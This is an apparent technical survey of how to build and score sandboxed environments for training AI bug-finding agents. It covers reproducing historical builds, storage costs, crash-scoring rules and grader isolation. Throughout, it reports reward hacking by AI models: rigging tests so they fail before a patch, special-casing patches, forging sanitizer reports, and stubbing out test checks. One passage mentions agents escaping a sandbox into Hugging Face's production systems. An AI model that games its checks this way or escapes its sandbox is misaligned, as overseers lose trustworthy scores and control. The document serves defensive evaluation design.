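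| Components | Bugs tried | Reproduced with Google's tool | Reproduced with ARVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2–4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5–10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| More than 10 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 81 |

Google's tool returns the main project to the commit with the bug but leaves its dependencies at their current versions. The image-processing program ImageMagick relies on 15 components whose interfaces change often, so an old ImageMagick usually won't compile against new ones. ARVO changes only the download commands in the build process, so that each fetches the version from the time of that commit. If the bug's record doesn't give an exact version, ARVO estimates it from the date. ARVO also uses a base image from the same period and replaces dead links. The PCRE library, for example, moved from a Subversion server to GitHub, which broke every build script that used the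 old address.

The team switched these features off to see how much each contributed. Of the 81 bugs, ARVO could still reproduce 46 without the old dependency versions, 50 without the matching base image, and 54 without the repaired links. With none of the three, it reproduced 34, slightly fewer than Google's tool. The team found only 53 missing resources over eight years, and finding replacement links takes a few hours per season.

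An earlier version of the paper, *ARVO* (2024), reported lower success rates of 63% for ARVO and 13% for Google's tool. The two versions tested different sets of bugs, so the figures don't show how much either tool improved. Google has since merged ARVO's reproducer into OSS-Fuzz.

Dropping every target that fails to build also changes the task set. In this sample, Google's tool reproduced none of the 24 bugs in builds with five or more components, so an agent trained on the remaining targets would never have seen a project like ImageMagick.

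Some failures come from errors in the bug records rather than the build. Mei and colleagues found wrong information in 14.5% of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records, such as crashes nobody could trigger reliably and commits that didn't fix the bug they were supposed to. They detected these errors by also running the PoC on Google's archived program. If that program didn't behave as recorded either, repairing the build wouldn't help.

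The Linux kernel is easier to rebuild because it has a single build system. The team took 144 kernel bugs from syzbot, Google's kernel-fuzzing service, and found that 44 referred to commits no longer available in the main history. They reproduced 78 of the remaining 100. Only two failed to build, and the other 20 built but didn't crash in time, typically because the bug depended on timing.

### When a model repairs the build

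Lee and colleagues had coding agents reconstruct the old environments for SEC-bench Pro, since hundreds of bugs were too many to do by hand. Each agent gets a sandbox with a shell and build tools, the original bug report, the known PoC and the expected type of error. The agent builds the target at the reported revision, runs the PoC, and adjusts build arguments or dependency versions until the crash matches the report. It then submits build files for a vulnerable image and a repaired one, and the crash output it recorded.

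A bug must pass two automatic checks to enter the benchmark. The first runs the known PoC several times on the vulnerable image, and at least one run must produce the expected type of error. The second applies the developers' patch, rebuilds the target with the same settings, and runs the PoC several times again, and none of these runs may crash or time out.

These checks reject a target that doesn't crash, and one that crashes for an unrelated reason that the patch doesn't fix. But they can still accept an altered target. Suppose the agent that rebuilds the image parser adds a compiler flag that shrinks the buffer to 16 bytes. The 205-byte PoC still overflows it in `parse_image`. Once the patch adds `if (len > 64) return -1;`, the parser rejects the PoC, so the target passes both checks. But the unpatched target also crashes on the 37-byte file, which the published parser reads correctly.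 A bug finder could then earn a reward for that file without tampering with anything.

There is no sign that this happened in SEC-bench Pro, but an agent that keeps adjusting build arguments until something crashes could do it by accident. The operator can reduce the risk by comparing the agent's build files with the project's own, and by running the sample files from the project's test suite, since hardly any of them should crash.

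The second check has another weakness. Mei and colleagues reviewed some of the commits that appeared to fix a bug and found that several had changed only the harness or the compiler settings, so the PoC no longer crashed the target but the bug remained.

Models that repair environments sometimes cheat. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) describe a benchmark in which coding agents make 20 consecutive changes to a Python project. To test each environment, they applied the developers' own patches in order and ran the hidden tests after each one. Of 397 environments, 225 passed immediately. In the other 172, the developers' code failed at some point, so agents would have been penalized for faults in the environment. GPT-5.6, which could edit only the Dockerfile, repaired 167 of these, and the team dropped the remaining five.

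The tests for each change had to fail before the developers' patch and pass after it. An audit then found that in some images the model had added code that turned a pass into a fail before the patch, which produced the required pattern. Other images contained a modified patching command that treated the developers' patches as a special case, or libraries that behaved differently when they detected the name of a hidden test. The team dropped 32 environments, about a fifth of those the model had repaired. Cuadron and Gupta write that "the acceptance instrument had run inside the artifact it certified". An operator who scores a bug finder in its own workspace makes the same mistake later in the process.

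The team then rebuilt its verifier with two containers. The agent works in one, and only the project's Git data passes to the other, which starts as a new copy of the same image. The hidden tests are in a layer that only the administrator account can read, and the agent's code runs without administrator rights. The verifier collects the results in memory rather than from a report file. All 20 dishonest submissions the team tried scored 0, and all five unusual but legitimate ones scored 1. A later search of 26,355 recorded attempts found no confirmed case of an agent defeating the grader, although the team used automatic detectors and reviewed only a sample.

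In bug finding, the operator can likewise start the workspace and the scorer from the same image, so a PoC that works on the agent's unmodified build should also work in the scorer. But the agent can read everything in that image, so the operator has to keep the reference PoC elsewhere.

### Building again or copying the stored image

Cuadron and Gupta tie each task to an image digest, and they certify that exact image, not a rebuild of it. A second build from the same Dockerfile will rarely be identical. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) studied 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile and found that only 56% produced an image. Of those, 2.7% produced exactly the same bytes when built twice. Changes to the build infrastructure raised this to 21.3%. The remaining differences came largely from developers' choices, such as leaving caches and logs in the image or not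 fixing package versions.

These were ordinary repositories, and an operator who pins everything should do better. Many of the differences are harmless, since a program with a different timestamp in its files still crashes on the same inputs. But the operator can't tell from a hash whether a difference is harmless or comes from a new library version that moves or removes the bug.

If the agent can't alter any part of the build, rebuilding for each scoring and copying a stored image both keep the agent's edits out. But with a rebuild, the operator scores on a different build from the one they tested. Suppose 1% of rebuilds fail for reasons such as a full disk or a race between parallel compiler processes. With 1,000 scorings per training step, about ten attempts would not be properly scored. If the training system records a failed build as a reward of 0, it penalises some correct PoCs. In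 the earlier group with 4 valid files among 16 attempts, a failed rebuild for one valid file lowers the average reward to 0.1875, and that attempt's advantage falls from +0.75 to −0.1875. The model then learns to avoid the steps that found the bug. The training system should leave attempts with failed rebuilds out of the update.

A stored image fixes the files but doesn't guarantee the same result every time. Cuadron and Gupta dropped four chains because their tests gave different results on an identical digest, and they didn't accept a pass on a second try as proof that a task was sound. In bug finding, PoCs that depend on the timing of two threads can also give different results on the same image.

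The sandbox software can also affect the result. Engineers at Tencent use gVisor to run millions of sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning. gVisor handles a program's system calls itself, which reduces the program's contact with the host's kernel. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding cases. After some repairs to gVisor, 86.91% of cases passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. About 13% failed even without gVisor, largely because of unreliable tests, incomplete build environments and faults in the datasets. gVisor is also slower at some operations, which made certain race conditions in parallel builds more frequent. An operator should therefore test the stored image in the same kind of sandbox used for scoring.

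The scorer still has to rebuild the target if the task includes a repair, because it must compile the agent's patch. An operator also has to rebuild after changing the sanitizer or finding a mistake in the build files, and should then treat the result as a new image and run the admission checks again.

### Cost at training scale

*MiMo-V2.6* gives a realistic scale, with about 60 cybersecurity tasks and 1,000 attempts to score in each training step. Suppose, for illustration, that one build takes 40 core-minutes, which is 40 minutes on one processor core or, at best, five minutes on eight. Build times for real projects vary a great deal, and LibreOffice, for example, takes several hours to compile.

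*Sandman* (2026), a paper on a sandbox service for training agents, measured how long it takes to start a container for grading coding tasks. The median was 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to download it first. Combining these measurements with the illustrative build time gives the following totals for one training step:

| Method | Total per step |
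|---|---|
| Rebuild for each of 1,000 scorings | about 670 core-hours of compiling |
| Build once for each of 60 tasks | 40 core-hours of compiling, only the first time a task appears |
| Copy a stored image, with a download each time | about 4.8 hours of start-up time |
| Copy an image already on the machine | about 1.1 hours of start-up time |

The start-up times are sums over 1,000 containers, so with 100 starting at once, the last row comes to about 41 seconds.

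The difference is large, but rebuilding wouldn't necessarily be too expensive. At $0.05 per core-hour, the rate that Cuadron and Gupta assume for a virtual processor, 670 core-hours cost about $33. A hypothetical run of 1,000 steps would then cost about $33,000, compared with the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. If each agent submits ten files and the scorer rebuilds for every one, the cost rises to about $330,000, roughly what Xiaomi spent on all its grading. The wait is a bigger drawback, because an agent that has to wait five minutes to find out whether a file crashed the target can try far fewer files. But the stronger reason to store the image is that the operator knows which build it has tested.

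Preparing the images takes much more computing. The most recent rebuild of the ARVO dataset took about four weeks on a server with 192 cores, or roughly 129,000 core-hours. So far, 6,138 of 8,921 bugs have been reproduced, which works out to about 21 core-hours per reproduced bug. This includes searching for the commit that fixed each bug, which requires compiling many versions of the project. An operator who needs only the vulnerable version and one repaired version would use much less computing.

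Keeping images also takes up storage. Mei and colleagues provide 12,276 images, one vulnerable and one fixed for each bug, and no single machine in a training cluster is likely to hold them all. A machine that lacks an image has to download it, which takes up most of the start-up time. *Readie* (2026), a paper on fast sandboxes for agents, reports that a sandbox with a custom image took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the image. *Firepool* (2026) reports that containers with graphics processors at LinkedIn took 22 to 35 seconds to start when a 12.2-gigabyte image was already on the machine. When the machine had to download the image, average start-up times over one month were 1.3 to 3.4 minutes for containers with one graphics processor and 1.7 to 7.5 minutes for those with eight. A bug-finding scorer doesn't need a graphics processor, but large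 images would cause similar delays.

The operator can send all 16 attempts at a task to the same machine, so that one download serves the whole group. A slow download can otherwise leave an attempt without a score. In a trial with 280 tasks, Sandman allowed each sandbox 120 seconds to become ready, and nine tasks ended without a verdict.

Start-up times also depend on the kind of sandbox. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the slowest systems took more than a hundred times as long to start as the fastest, and that the difference matters most for short jobs. Running a PoC is a short job, so start-up can take longer than the run.

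Operators can reduce the wait further by starting containers before anyone needs them. In Sandman's training runs, this cut the median wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the idle containers raised the total processor time reserved for sandboxes to 2.46 times the original amount. Six seconds hardly matter when a long attempt is scored once at the end, but for an agent that submits 100 files and waits for each result, the total wait falls from about ten minutes to 12 seconds.

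Sandman can also check a container's state and reuse it. The check takes about half a second or less, and reuse reduced the number of new containers per grading by 29%. This may be reasonable for ordinary coding tasks, but a successful PoC may take control of the program that reads it, so the check would have to detect changes made by an attacker. Operators of bug-finding agents should discard the container after each run, even though this takes a few extra seconds.

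## Running the submitted input and deciding whether it counts

Scoring a file takes only seconds once the operator has a tested image and a disposable container, but deciding whether the result counts is harder. A file can make the target print a false crash report, and a real crash may come from a different bug than the one in the task. Some genuine PoCs crash the program only part of the time.

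### One scoring from start to finish

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* tests whether bug-finding agents waste time on decoys, pieces of code that look vulnerable but that no input can trigger. Each agent has a read-only copy of the source and up to three hours to find as many distinct crashes as it can. It may build and run the project itself, and it sends each candidate file to a verification server with a command called `submit_poc`.

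Suppose the target is the image parser and the agent submits the 205-byte PoC. The server copies the file to `/tmp/poc` in a fresh container and runs the harness on it. With Docker, an operator could do much the same with this command:

```sh
docker run --rm --network=none --memory=2g \
  --pids-limit=64 --user=1000 --read-only \
  -v /queue/81/poc:/tmp/poc:ro \
  parser@sha256:77ab... /out/image_fuzzer /tmp/poc
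```

The options cut off the network, cap memory at two gigabytes and processes at 64, and run the harness as an ordinary user on a read-only file system. Docker deletes the container when the program ends. The command sets no time limit, because an input that took over the container could stop a timer inside it. The code that starts the container should instead kill it after, say, 60 seconds.

The harness prints the heap-buffer-overflow report and exits with a non-zero code. The server counts a run as a crash if it produces a report from AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer or UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects errors such as integer overflow. It also counts a run that ends with a segmentation fault or an abort. A run that only times out, leaks memory or gets killed doesn't count.

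A check that looked only at the exit code would get some of these cases wrong, because a program that the system kills for using too much memory also ends with a non-zero code. A file that declares an image a million pixels wide can cause that without any out-of-bounds access. The server misses some real bugs by not counting files that are slow to process or use too much memory, since a parser that hangs on a tiny file is a denial-of-service problem. But counting them would give agents an easy way to earn the reward.

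The server then computes a crash signature, which consists of the sanitizer, the crash type and the top three stack frames (the innermost function calls). It first removes frames that belong to the sanitizer or the C library, and strips build paths and address offsets from the rest. For the parser, this drops `__asan_memcpy` and leaves `parse_image` at the top. The agent gets back two fields:

```
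{"triggered": true, "unique_crash": 1}
```

The second field, `unique_crash`, is the number of distinct signatures so far. If the agent next submits a file with a length byte of 65, `triggered` is true again but `unique_crash` stays at 1, so the agent knows it has hit the same bug and can move on. If `triggered` is false, the agent can change the file or drop the idea.

The final result is the number of distinct signatures among the saved PoCs that crash again when replayed after the session, so the agent's claims and the server's earlier replies don't affect it.

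The study treats this number as an approximation of the number of bugs. One mistake in a helper function can produce several signatures if the program calls the helper from several places, and two different mistakes can lead to the same bad access. This hardly matters when comparing agents with and without decoys. It matters more in training, because an agent rewarded per signature could get more reward by reaching one easy bug along five routes than by finding a second bug.

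### Why a clean target can still give false evidence

The operator built the target from untouched source, but the agent chose the data it reads, so some of what it prints may also come from the agent. Forging a report doesn't even require a script. Suppose the image parser printed the contents of any file it didn't recognise:

```c
fprintf(stderr, "bad file: %.*s\n", (int)size, data);
```

The agent could submit a text file containing a complete AddressSanitizer report, with `parse_image` in the right place. The parser would reject the file and print the report. An oracle that only searched the output for a matching type and function would accept the submission, even though the parser handled the file correctly.

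The operator can prevent this by having AddressSanitizer write its reports to a separate file and exit with a code the target never uses, such as 86. An input that can only make the target print text can't produce the report file or the exit code.

An input that takes over the target process can produce both. AddressSanitizer's checks run inside that process, so code that the agent runs there can write a false report to the same file and exit with code 86. It can also send the process a segmentation fault signal. To run code there, the agent needs a real memory bug that the sanitizer doesn't stop, for example in a library the operator compiled without it. But with one such bug, the agent could forge a report for every other bug in the same program.

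The code that decides the reward should therefore run outside the container. It should get the exit status from the container software, read only a limited amount of output, and treat every line as text the agent may have written. This keeps the input from changing the acceptance rule or the stored rewards. The report can still be forged, because the target produces it. Running the same input on a patched build helps catch this, since a forged report unrelated to the bug will usually appear there too. An input that can run its own code might still detect which build it is in and behave differently.

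ExploitBench has a stronger test for some of its tasks, which checks whether a script can read memory it shouldn't be able to reach. Lee and Brumley's grader writes a random 32-bit number into that memory, calls a function supplied by the agent, and checks whether the function returns the number. Guessing would work about once in 4.3 billion tries. A separate channel carries the result, but it is open in the process the script is attacking, so a script with full control could write to it directly. The team searches the records for such writes after each run.

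A scorer that only looks for crashes has no such secret to check, so it has to rely on weaker evidence. In the kernel tasks of SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues make that evidence harder for the PoC to fake. The PoC runs in a virtual machine, and the grader reads sanitizer reports from the log that the machine's kernel writes to its serial port. Normally, only a program with administrator rights can write to that log, but 39 of the 137 kernel bugs require those rights.

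The input can also attack the sandbox. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* mentions a July 2026 incident in which agents in an internal evaluation exploited an unknown flaw, escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The scoring container should therefore hold nothing worth stealing, in particular no reference PoCs or credentials for the training system.

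### Which crashes to accept

An oracle that accepts any crash works only if the target has no other bugs that are easier to trigger, which is rarely true. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, complex C and C++ projects have dozens of crashes that an input can reach. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026), a summary of a talk by Brumley, reports that even in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest for automated systems, half the problems that experts made by hand had bugs their makers didn't know about. If every crash earns the reward, a model in training can keep submitting the easiest one and never learn to find the others.

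Lee and colleagues measured the effect by grading the same submissions under different rules. They compared an any-crash rule with the number of tasks an agent had really solved, as established with the help of manual review:

| Agent and target | Really solved | Solved under the any-crash rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Linux kernel | 106 | 116 |
| GPT-5.5, V8 | 49 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, V8 | 23 | 42 |
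| Kimi K2.5, V8 | 2 | 7 |

On V8, the rule inflated the weaker agents' scores more. Kimi K2.5 often crashed the engine but rarely through the right bug. If trained with this rule, such a model would receive most of its rewards for crashes caused by other bugs.

**Crash before the patch, no crash after it.** CyberGym's rule needs no reference report and no judgment about which function should crash.

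The rule does need a good patch. If the developers had written `len > 128` by mistake, a file with a length byte of 100 would crash both builds, and the rule would reject a correct PoC. The rule can also accept a PoC for the wrong bug when the two builds differ in more than the fix. If the later version also changed the signature from `IMG1` to `IMG2`, it would reject every old file at the first check, so the rule would accept a PoC for any bug in the old parser. For these reasons, *MiMo-V2.6* rejects the rule as a source of training rewards.

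In the first version of their benchmark, Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by counting a crash in the patched build as a separate kind of success. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.2% on that measure. The measure credits a PoC that still triggers the bug after a bad patch, but it can also credit an unrelated bug.

On SEC-bench Pro, the before-and-after rule discarded 204 of 464 valid successes, or 44%. For GPT-5.5, it discarded 56 of 106 on Linux and 31 of 49 on V8. One discarded PoC, for the kernel bug CVE-2023-31248, caused the expected crash, but the patched kernel still crashed on a closely related bug.

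The 44% probably overstates the problem for file parsers. Lee and colleagues required the patched build to exit cleanly, so their rule also rejected a PoC if the patched program ended with a harmless error code or the run failed for technical reasons. An operator could avoid those losses by requiring only that the patched build produce no sanitizer report. The remaining losses come from incomplete patches, and the paper doesn't report the two groups separately.

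The crash oracle in *MiMo-V2.6* rewards a PoC only if its sanitizer report matches the original bug's report in both the type of error and the topmost stack frame that belongs to the project. A simple text comparison can check this, so scoring takes very little compute and always gives the same verdict for the same file and report. The task description also comes from the original report, so the agent is graded on the bug it was asked to find.

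However, a single bug can crash a program in more than one place. Suppose a bad header makes a program store the wrong picture width, and two functions later use that width to fill a buffer. The reference report lists only one of them, so an agent that triggers the crash in the other gets no credit for finding the same bug. The rule could also accept a different bug. If it compares only function names, a second overflow elsewhere in `parse_image` would pass. The team published no error rates for this rule, so it is unclear how often either error happens.

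Lee and colleagues run each PoC on the vulnerable build, the patched build and the newest version of the project. The newest version helps when the original patch was incomplete and later fixes completed it. A language model then reads all three outputs, the task details and the PoC's source, and classifies the result as "verified", "unsure" or "illegal". The result is "unsure" when the right crash occurred but one of the other builds failed for technical reasons, and the team counts that as a success.

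The judge credited 455 successes, of which 451 were correct, and missed 13. That gives it a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{451}{455} = 0.991, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{451}{464} = 0.972.$$

The judge made errors only on Linux, and none on the browser engines, where the sanitizer report gives the exact file and line. This suggests that much of its advantage over the cruder rules comes from comparing the crash with the expected one, which Xiaomi's text comparison also does. The paper's example of the any-crash rule's mistakes is a V8 script that stopped the engine at an internal check, though the task required an AddressSanitizer crash. Comparing crash types would have rejected that script without a model. It would probably also have accepted the PoC for CVE-2023-31248, since the crash had the expected type and occurred in the expected file.

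Using such a judge for training raises two problems. First, Xiaomi's team objects that a model can return different verdicts on the same PoC, which makes the reward noisy. SEC-bench Pro allows several judgments with a majority vote, but this multiplies the compute required. Second, the judge reads text written by the agent, which could add a comment to a JavaScript PoC claiming that the patched build crashed only because of a full disk. The judge's precision was measured on agents that had not been trained against it, whereas training would reward any wording that got a PoC accepted.

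Precision also depends on the share of good submissions. A judge that accepts 2% of bad PoCs has high precision if most submissions are good. But if 98 of 100 submissions are bad, which is realistic early in training on hard tasks, it accepts about two bad PoCs along with the two good ones, so its precision is only about 50%.

For training on known bugs with a clear sanitizer report, the text comparison seems to work best. An operator can check it by having people review a sample of accepted and rejected files, and can use a model to pick out the doubtful ones. The three-build method suits kernel bugs and bugs with several crash sites better.

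A bug nobody has found before has no reference report or patch. ZenML describes an "audit task" for this case. The agent tries to find as many bugs as it can, and the scorer groups the crashes by stack trace. The score multiplies recall, the share of known bugs found, by precision, the share of submissions that trigger a bug. An agent that finds three of four known bugs, with six of its ten files causing a crash, scores 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. If it also sent 100 random files that did nothing, precision would fall to 5% and the score to about 0.04. When a crash reveals a new bug, the operators can add that bug to the known ones.

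None of these rules helps with a bug that doesn't crash the program. Lee and Brumley note that errors in V8's just-in-time compiler often make it produce wrong machine code without misusing memory, so neither a sanitizer nor a comparison of exit signals detects them.

### Crashes that don't repeat

Sometimes a file crashes the agent's build but not the scorer's, even though the agent is honest and the bug is real. Differences in compiler flags and resource limits are common causes. If the scorer allows less memory than the workspace, a large allocation may fail, and the program may exit before it reaches the bug.

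Memory layout can also affect whether a bug is detected. The image parser's overflow always runs into AddressSanitizer's forbidden strip after the buffer, because `memcpy` writes one byte after another. But if a program takes a position from the file and reads a single byte 5,000 bytes away, the read may skip the strip and land inside another valid object, depending on where the program put its objects in that run. Bugs that depend on the timing of two threads are even less predictable, since a busy scoring machine may run the threads in a different order.

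A shared image and identical flags and limits remove the avoidable differences. For the rest, the scorer has to run the file more than once. If each run crashes independently with probability $p$, the chances over three runs are

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^3, \quad P(\text{majority}) = 3p^2(1-p)+p^3, \quad P(\text{all}) = p^3.$$

| Chance of a crash in one run | At least one of three | Majority | All three |
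|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 99% | 86% |

If a PoC crashes the target 60% of the time, whether it counts depends more on the acceptance rule than on any further change the agent could make to the file. A rule requiring three crashes in three runs would reject it nearly four times out of five.

One crash is enough to show that a bug exists, provided the sanitizer report is genuine and matches the task. Lee and colleagues' grader therefore stops at the first crash. It runs a PoC up to three times, for at most 300 seconds each, with extra time for the kernel, and accepts a clean exit only if every run exits cleanly.

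ExploitBench credits a capability only if the script demonstrates it in all three rounds of a grading call. Each call starts the V8 shell twelve times, because every round covers two builds with two configurations each. The grader changes the random values and the memory layout between rounds. Lee and Brumley accept that this gives too little credit to unreliable exploits, because they want exploits to be reliable and because the rule defeats scripts that contain a memory address the agent saw in an earlier run. Such a script might work once by luck but will almost never work three times.

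The rule is less strict for unreliable exploits than it looks, because agents can submit as often as they like and keep any capability they have once shown. An exploit that works 60% of the time passes one grading with a probability of 22%. If the agent submits it ten times and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is

$$1-(1-0.6^3)^{10} \approx 0.91.$$

An operator who wants to measure reliability should therefore replay the final file after the session and count only that result. But a single replay would take away the credit for a PoC with $p = 0.6$ in 40% of cases. For bug finding, it would be fairer to run the final file several times and give credit if at least one run succeeds.

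The patched build needs more runs than the vulnerable one, because a clean run is weaker evidence than a crash. For example, an input might trigger an unrelated timing bug that crashes either build in 30% of runs. With three runs on each build, the input has a 66% chance of crashing the vulnerable build at least once and a 34% chance of never crashing the patched one, so it passes the before-and-after test 23% of the time. With 20 runs on the patched build, that falls to about 0.05%.

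The judge should put technical failures in a separate category from crashes and harmless exits, as it does in SEC-bench Pro. In training, however, the operator shouldn't leave every timeout or memory failure out of the update, because an agent that expected to fail could then avoid the negative advantage by submitting a file that makes the target hang. A safer rule is to exclude only failures that happen before the target starts reading the file, such as a broken image download, and to treat later ones as no crash.

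### What to tell the agent after each submission

An agent with its own build can do most of its debugging there, so the scorer only has to report whether the file also works on the clean target. The server in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* returns little more than that. An agent that can only submit files depends much more on the scorer's reply, so CyberGym returns the exit code and the program's output.

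As in the Wireshark run, an agent told only "no crash" may not know why its file failed. In a run on the XML library libxml2, Qwen3.8-Flash suspected that a piece of code was a decoy but kept returning to it and submitted five files, none of which caused a crash. Each reply could have meant either that no input could reach the crash or that the file was nearly right. More detail would not have shown which was true here, because the decoys depend on mathematical problems that are hard to solve without a secret key.

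Returning the full output also lets the agent read the scorer's container. If a JavaScript PoC can open files, it can print a stored reference PoC, and the scorer will return it in the output. A data file that exploits the target could do the same. ExploitBench avoids this by returning only a list of capabilities. Lee and Brumley also run each grading in a new directory that the grader deletes afterwards, so a script can't leave anything behind for the next one.

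An agent can learn something even from yes-or-no replies if it can ask many times. A call to the verification server takes about 10 to 30 seconds, and the server doesn't limit the number of calls, so an agent could make 360 to 1,080 calls in a row in three hours. If the reply shows only whether the clean target crashed, the agent mostly learns what it could have learned from its own build. It learns more if the reply depends on hidden information.

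If the operator withholds the bug's location but the scorer returns "right bug" or "wrong bug", an agent that knows a dozen ways to crash the target can submit all twelve and learn which one earns the reward. That is a reasonable way to solve a task whose description already specifies the function, as in Xiaomi's training. But in a test of whether the agent can find a bug without help, the scorer's feedback reveals part of the answer.

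Output from the patched build is riskier to show the agent because it can reveal the bug. The patched image parser, for example, might print "length exceeds 64", which describes the mistake exactly. Until the attempt ends, the scorer should report only what happened on the vulnerable build and withhold the patched build's results and any comparison with a hidden reference.

Limiting submissions reduces the remaining leakage, but it also discourages an honest agent from checking its work. An agent with its own build doesn't need hundreds of calls to the scorer. Ten or twenty would usually be enough to find a forgotten edit or a difference in flags, and would leave little room for working out hidden information by trial and error.

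## What still gets through when scoring is separate

A scorer can check only the submitted file and the target's behaviour, so some false successes will pass however well the operator isolates it. Three research teams have measured how much cheating a separate scorer prevents. They studied coding and general agent tasks, where the scorer usually has to run the agent's code, and none scored crashes, so their percentages don't apply to bug finding. Most of the cheating that still got through does have an equivalent in bug finding.

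### What isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues based BenchShield, their system for detecting reward hacking, on seven conditions for a trustworthy score:

- The agent can't see hidden material, such as the expected answers.
- The agent can't change anything the scorer relies on.
- Only the declared submission passes from the agent to the scorer.
- The score comes from the scorer and not from a file the agent could have written.
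- Crashes, timeouts and malformed results during scoring don't count as success.
- Logs, feedback and leftover files don't reveal protected information or affect later runs.
- A submission that passes the check really does what the task asked for.

The team then examined 419 recorded episodes of cheating across 178 tasks. For each episode, they asked whether one of six common isolation measures alone would have made it impossible. A task counted as fixed for a condition only if the measure blocked every episode of cheating on that task under that condition.

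| Measure, used alone | Affected tasks it would have fixed |
|---|---|
| Separate scorer | 82–95% for each of the first four conditions |
| Hiding the scorer's files until the check | Most of the same gain for hidden material |
| Running the agent as an ordinary user | About half for hidden material and for changes to the scorer |
| Read-only task files | A third for changes to the scorer |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | 2% |
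| Blocking the network | 2% |

None of the measures affected failures that are scored as successes, or checks that don't test the task's goal. Both depend on how the scorer interprets a result, which stays the same wherever the scorer runs.

These shares come from past runs, so an agent that found one route blocked might have tried another. The 2% for blocking the network also reflects tasks in which agents mostly found shortcuts locally. In Avalon-M1's coding tasks, by contrast, agents often fetched answers over the network.

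The paper also reports reward hacking in 314 (69%) of the 456 runs that the team selected from more than 31,000 and labelled by hand. Some of these runs came from experiments that deliberately elicited cheating, so the figure doesn't show how often agents cheat on their own.

### When the attacker can read the check

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, let attackers look for whatever separation had left open. They first moved each task's scorer into a clean container that received only a list of output files. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, then read the scorer's code and tried to earn the reward without doing the task. The same model, in a second role, repaired whatever the attack had exploited. After up to 15 rounds of this, stronger models attacked the result. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful of them, with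 these success rates per attempt on 102 command-line tasks:

| What the attacker received | Original task | After separation | After separation and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the check | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| A list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The scorer's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The often-cited 63% therefore applies to an attacker that has read the scorer's code, on tasks the team had already separated and repaired. Separation alone stopped most of the known exploits but barely hindered an attacker that had read the code. BenchShield's results look better because Zheng and colleagues counted routes that agents had already used, whereas Opus 5 could search for new ones.

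The attacker found many ways to cheat because the scorer still ran the agent's code. One task asked for a fix to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. At first, the agent's whole working directory was copied to the new container, so the agent's own tests could replace the real ones. The first repair copied only the file with the fix and added tests the agent couldn't edit. The attacker then put code in that file that replaced the tests' number-comparison function with one that did nothing. After further repairs, the attacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on the final version.

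Limiting what passes to the scorer made a large difference. When the team repaired only the scorer and left the list of files unchanged, Opus 5 succeeded in 86.6% of attempts instead of 63.1%.

A submission that is only a 205-byte image file contains no code for the scorer to load, so the Astropy attacks have no equivalent unless the file first exploits a bug that lets it run code. The 63% is therefore probably much too high for data files. A JavaScript PoC is closer to the Astropy case because it runs as a program in the process that produces the crash report, but nobody has measured a rate for such scripts.

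A bug-finding agent may still be able to work out what the scorer looks for. The crash oracle in *MiMo-V2.6* compares only the type and location of the crash, and an agent that knows which bug to trigger can often infer both from the source code.

### Judging the result outside the test container

Houlamy and colleagues point out that Zeng's scorer still produces its verdict in the same environment where the agent's code runs. Their framework, SplitBench, separates running a test from judging it. In one task, the agent extends a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`. The original test puts the expression, the expected value and the comparison in one file, which runs in an environment the agent's code can take over.

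SplitBench sends only the expression into the container. A small program there returns whatever the language's interpreter produced, and trusted code outside compares it with `"ace"`. The agent's code can fake a message that all tests passed, but this no longer affects the score. It can also fake the returned value, but the test passes only if that value is correct.

While converting the benchmark tasks to this format, coding agents wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them. SplitBench accepted none, partly because the team admitted a converted task only if it rejected every attack prepared for it.

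In a later, more informative test, Claude Opus 5.5 made one attempt at each of 180 converted tasks, with all the grading code but not the expected answers. The model's safeguards stopped 12 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126 of the remaining 168, or 75%. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, five reproduced public answers, three faked the requested feature, and one exploited a mistake in the conversion. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench, though the instructions prohibited attacks on the container and the network.

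The remaining 25% is much lower than Zeng's 63%, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Zeng's attacker could also read any expected answers written into the test code, which SplitBench withheld.

Mistakes in setting up the separation can undo it. In one SplitBench conversion, a comment in the grading code contained the expected chess move, and the attacker read it. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a study of agents that repair faulty systems, reports that an agent used a flaw in an earlier version of a task to run its own code on the grading machine.

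A crash scorer can use the same split by having trusted code outside the container read the sanitizer's report. But the split helps less here, because the expected answer is rarely secret. An agent that has to trigger a heap-buffer-overflow in `parse_image` already knows what a forged report should contain. The operator could withhold a detail, such as the line where the program allocates the buffer, but an agent with the source code can usually work that out.

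### Irrelevant crashes and partial credit

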